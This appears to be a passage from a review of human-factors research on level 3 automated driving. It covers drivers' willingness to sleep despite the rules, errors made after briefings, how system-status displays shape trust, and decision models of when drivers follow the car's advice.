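Of the 17 drivers who might sleep, three thought after the first drive that it was allowed and three did not know. Even if correcting these six had persuaded them all never to sleep, 11 of the 30 drivers would still have been willing to, knowing that it was against the rules.

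Ignorance of the rule probably played some part. After the sixth drive, all five drivers who still did not know it were in the group that might sleep, a borderline result (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.05). But those who might sleep were also more convinced than the other drivers that the system worked as it should, and felt less need to monitor it. By the sixth drive they also trusted it more.

Wörle and Metz then interviewed 22 of the drivers face to face. Only seven said they would sleep, and three were unsure. Some may have been reluctant to admit that they would, and the questionnaire had also used a very low threshold for counting drivers as willing. The seven gave practical reasons. One had children at home and saw the car as a place for some time alone, and another wanted to catch up on sleep. Several would wait until they had more experience with the system. One would sleep after driving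 the same route many times without a take-over request.

Only four interviewees thought that a sleeping driver could respond properly to a take-over request, or that it depended on how deep the sleep was. The rest thought it was impossible, so at least three of the seven who said they would sleep must also have thought that a sleeping driver could not respond properly.

Many drivers who would not sleep gave distrust as the reason. One said that the car was a machine and something could happen at any time. Others were afraid of missing a take-over request or felt responsible for other people.

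The sleepers may have learned from the experiment that a nap does no harm, which would give them little reason to stop napping. When the car issued a take-over request because of heavy rain, 11 of the drivers who might sleep were asleep. Ten of them rated the situation as harmless, and an observer saw only minor imperfections in seven of the 11 take-overs. The observer saw errors by seven of the ten awake drivers who would never sleep. That difference could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.2), and the researchers had designed the take-overs to be undemanding. In their earlier experiments, waking from stable sleep had considerably impaired drivers.

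This is good evidence that some drivers who know a rule still break it. It is weaker evidence about whether drivers act on what they know of the system's limits in general, because Wörle and Metz based their conclusion about drivers' mental models on one statement, "I am allowed to sleep". A driver's answer to it doesn't show whether they know where the system fails or how groggy people are when they wake. Falling asleep in a simulator also cannot hurt anyone, so fewer drivers might do it on the road.

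### Sixty-four errors after a briefing

Drivers can also hear a correct description of the system and still act on their earlier beliefs. Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) looked for this in *Mind Over Matter*, a study of 16 drivers in a Wizard-of-Oz car near Gothenburg. All the drivers received written information beforehand and a detailed briefing in the car. The briefing explained that level 3 would work only on certain roads, at up to 80 km/h, in free-flowing traffic and with clear lane markings, whereas level 2 was always available but left the driver responsible.

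The drivers spent about 45 minutes on a city highway and tried two displays. The researchers designed the second to show more clearly what the car could do and what the driver had to do.

| Error | First display | Second display | Drivers who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing something wrong or unnecessary, such as trying to switch on level 3 where it was unavailable | 19 | 18 | 5 |
| Confusing the modes | 10 | 15 | 8 |
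| Not taking the required action | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Drivers made 31 errors with the first display and 33 with the second, so the clearer display did not reduce the total. Novakazi and colleagues used the recordings and interviews to trace most of the errors in the first row to beliefs drivers already held. They attributed 12 to experience with other cars, 12 to expectations from sources such as magazines, and 11 to general confidence in automation. One driver thought anyone who trusted the car could use level 3 almost anywhere, although the briefing had listed where it worked.

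Every driver received the briefing and might have made more errors without it, so these results don't show that it was useless. Five drivers made all 37 errors in the first row, so those errors are weak evidence about the typical driver. The researchers did not check whether those five still remembered the briefing. They also assigned each error to a single cause, partly based on explanations that drivers gave afterwards, which may not be the real reasons.

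The errors also differ in how much they matter. If a driver tries to switch on level 3 in the wrong place and it doesn't activate, nothing happens. But some drivers let go of the wheel at level 2 because they believed the car was in charge, which is dangerous. Two of the drivers who kept supervising at level 3 mistook a take-over request for a reminder to hold the wheel properly, so they moved their hands instead of pressing the buttons to take over.

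### What moves drivers' trust

An introduction to a system can change how much drivers trust it before they use it. Novakazi and colleagues cite work by Kraus and others in which the size of this effect depended on what drivers already knew. In Beggiato's adaptive cruise control experiment, drivers lost trust when they met problems that the description they had been given left out.

Raising or lowering drivers' trust is easier than calibrating it so that they trust the car in thin mist but not in thick fog.

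One way to test calibration is to have drivers use both a poor system and a better one. In *Role of System Status Information in the Development of Trust*, Manser, Campbell and colleagues had 48 people in Texas who had never used level 2 or level 3 automation watch a training video. They then drove a simulated car four times, twice with a level 3 system and twice with a level 4 system. When lane markings were dirty, the level 3 car wandered in its lane while the level 4 car stayed steady. The level 3 car also drove too close behind motorcycles.

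Half of the participants had a basic display. For the other half, when the car met a limit, it also beeped and an icon flashed yellow.

| | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about the system, after first drive | 63.1% | 69.3% |
| Correct answers about the system, after second drive | 58.0% | 73.8% |
| Correct answers on what the driver should do, after second drive | 53.1% | 72.2% |
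| Trust after second drive, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 3.28 | 3.65 |

Training raised the share of correct answers from 43.5% to 60.7%. Driving the level 3 car afterwards did not reliably raise it further, although the car's faults were easy to see. Drivers' trust in the level 3 car fell by 0.22 points between the first and second drives, while their trust in the level 4 car did not change reliably. The drivers had therefore noticed that the level 3 car was worse and trusted it less, but had not learned much more about when it would fail.

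The messages about limits made no overall difference to understanding or trust. They may have been too vague, since a yellow icon and two beeps don't explain what the problem is. That would fit Matsuo's finding that drivers learned more when the car named the cause and explained it.

The questions may explain part of the gap in correct answers, because a level 4 car that can handle nearly every situation is easier to predict. The simulated level 3 car also drove worse than a car meant to drive unsupervised should. Manser and colleagues had not yet published how drivers responded when this car ran wide in a bend, so the published results don't show whether lower trust led to better take-overs.

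Trust tends to rise when drivers use a system that works well. L3Pilot, a European research project, studied repeated use of automated motorway driving in a simulator, in a Wizard-of-Oz car and on real roads. *L3/L4 long-term study about user experiences*, by Metz, Wörle and colleagues, reports that people in these studies got used to the systems over several drives, gained trust in them and rated them well.

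*Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur* (Metz, Wörle and colleagues, 2020) gives more detail on what appears to be the experiment in which drivers fell asleep. By the fourth session, drivers already trusted the system more, spent more time on side tasks and paid less attention to the road. Their reactions to take-over requests did not change. This is somewhat reassuring, but the car announced every take-over 15 seconds ahead and stopped safely if the driver did nothing. The system never failed without warning, so the experiment couldn't show how the reduced attention might affect safety in such a failure.

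### Do warnings put people off?

Teaching drivers about a system's limits can make them avoid using it in situations it could have handled. DeGuzman and Donmez's video and Boelhouwer's in-car tutor both seem to have had this effect. This evidence comes from level 2 automation, where drivers have to watch the road anyway and so lose less by switching the system off than they would at level 3.

At level 3, wary drivers may be more likely to keep watching the road than to switch the system off. In the German experiment, the drivers who would never sleep still used the system for about 90% of the first drive, compared with 93% for the others. But they spent only 62% of their time with the system on doing side tasks, compared with 89% for the others. By the sixth drive, the more wary group had reached 87%. This kind of under-use may therefore fade after a few good journeys, at least with a reliable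 system. However, these drivers had come to a laboratory to try an automated car, and people who distrust automation might not buy one or switch the system on at all.

Wariness is a drawback only when it is unjustified. A driver who avoids level 3 on a dry motorway because of a warning about fog needlessly gives up its benefits. But a driver who refuses to nap because "something could happen anytime" is making the right decision, even though the reason is vague.

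### Forgetting the limit, or not recognising it

A driver who leaves the system on in thick fog, despite having been taught about this limit, may have forgotten the lesson, never looked up, not realised the fog was thick enough for the limit to apply, or knowingly taken the risk. Researchers could often distinguish between these explanations by tracking drivers' eyes, then asking what they had noticed, what they remembered and why they had left the system on.

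Forgetting is a good explanation for errors about limits that drivers rarely meet, such as those that Beggiato's drivers lost from their mental models over two months. It explains the sleeping much less well, because 24 of the 29 drivers who answered after six drives knew that sleep was not allowed, two more than after the first drive. It is also not the obvious explanation for the Gothenburg errors, because the drivers had heard the briefing within about the previous hour. They may still have forgotten some of it, since it was detailed and covered two systems.

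Reminders can help drivers who forget a rule, especially if the car gives them just before they are needed, but not drivers who remember the rule and don't see that it applies.

Drivers often seem to know a limit but not recognise when conditions have reached it. In the AAA Foundation's experiment and the Polish study, most drivers left the system on in fog or where lane lines had faded, soon after training that covered such conditions. Many probably remembered the rule but did not think the conditions were bad enough to apply it.

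The written test by Matsuo and colleagues did not require this kind of judgement, which could be another reason why its scores predicted take-overs so weakly. However, drivers also needed little judgement at the final bend, because of the road sign there.

Practice with realistic scenes should help people recognise a limit, provided that some of the scenes are within the system's abilities. But training can't teach drivers to recognise every limit, because some can't be seen from the driver's seat. Two cars may need different visibility, so one could work in fog where the other could not. A driver may also be unable to see that a sensor is dirty or faulty. Only the car can detect such problems, and if it misses them, even an expert driver would not notice.

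### Deciding that the gain is worth the risk

Some drivers knew the rule against sleeping but might sleep anyway, and they would almost certainly recognise that they were going to sleep. Some of them were tired and may have fallen asleep unintentionally, since automated driving tends to make people drowsy. But those who looked forward to a nap had apparently decided it was worth the risk.

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, modelled decisions in this way. They asked 315 people in China to imagine a car that advised them what to do, and to rate the outcome of each choice from −10 to 10. In one case, another vehicle might be approaching a junction, and the car advised the driver either to avoid it or to carry on. These were the average ratings, on the assumption that the car's advice was correct:

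| | Car advises avoiding | Car advises carrying on |
|---|---|---|
| Driver avoids | 5.57 | 0.25 |
| Driver carries on | −3.96 | 2.77 |

The model then includes a probability *p* that the car is right when it advises carrying on. If the advice is wrong, the driver should have avoided the other vehicle, so the figures in the first column apply.

Value of carrying on = 2.77*p* − 3.96(1 − *p*)

Value of avoiding = 0.25*p* + 5.57(1 − *p*)

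The two are equal when *p* is about 0.79. By these ratings, a driver should carry on if the car's advice is right 90% of the time, but ignore it if it is right only 60% of the time. Teaching drivers how reliable the advice is could therefore change their decision without changing what they want.

In the model, two people with the same knowledge can decide differently because one values the saved time more. But its numbers aren't a guide to real driving, because the scale stops at −10, which is too narrow to reflect how much worse a death is than a short delay.

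Zhang and colleagues then tested how close people came to the best choice, using the average ratings from the questionnaire. With unlimited time, 54 people fell 15% short of the best possible total. Another 54 with a time limit fell 24% short when they had 2.5 seconds to decide, 38% with 1.5 seconds and 49% with half a second. One participant reported having "no time to think but to press what I hear". Under time pressure, people tended either to follow the car's advice or to choose the cautious option whatever it advised.

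Both groups responded to the car's advice by pressing keys in front of a monitor. They had no side task and never had to take the wheel, so this was a simplified version of a take-over decision. It is more plausible that drivers weigh gains against risks when they have time to decide, such as whether to nap, than in the last two seconds before a bend. In an emergency, a driver who knows the limits may have no time to use that knowledge.

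Instruction can correct mistaken beliefs about how likely a take-over request is. The driver who wanted to wait for many journeys without a request was sensible to look for evidence, but probably overrated it. Fifty journeys without a request are still compatible with an average of one request in about 17 journeys. A lesson could explain this and show how people perform when they have just woken up. Wörle and Metz's drivers had been told that they must stay alert but, judging by the published instructions, had not been told what happens to people who don't.

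Drivers still benefit from a nap after being taught the risks, and each uneventful nap will seem to confirm that the risk was small. Wörle and Metz doubt that education, or even the law, will be enough to keep drivers awake, and recommend cars that can detect when a driver is falling asleep. A camera that wakes drowsy drivers works even if they ignored the lesson or never had one. United Nations rules already require level 3 cars to keep checking that the driver is available to take over.

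### Looking somewhere else

Level 3 drivers can know a limit well, be able to recognise it and intend to act on it, but be watching a film when it arises. By the sixth drive in the German experiment, drivers who might sleep typically looked at the road 11% of the time, and the others 20%. Looking away matters less when the system issues a take-over request, because the signal alerts drivers. If the system fails silently, they might have only a second or two to notice.

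Matsuo's drivers had no side task, so the link between understanding and earlier take-overs may be weaker, or absent, among drivers who are reading. Researchers could test this by repeating the silent failure with half of the drivers working on a laptop. If the explanations helped only the drivers without a laptop, knowing the limits would be of little use when drivers are doing something else, which is the situation level 3 is sold for.

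Telling drivers to look up more often would help them notice a problem, but it would bring back the supervision that level 3 is meant to remove. A lesson could instead focus on moments when drivers are already looking, such as just before they switch the system on.
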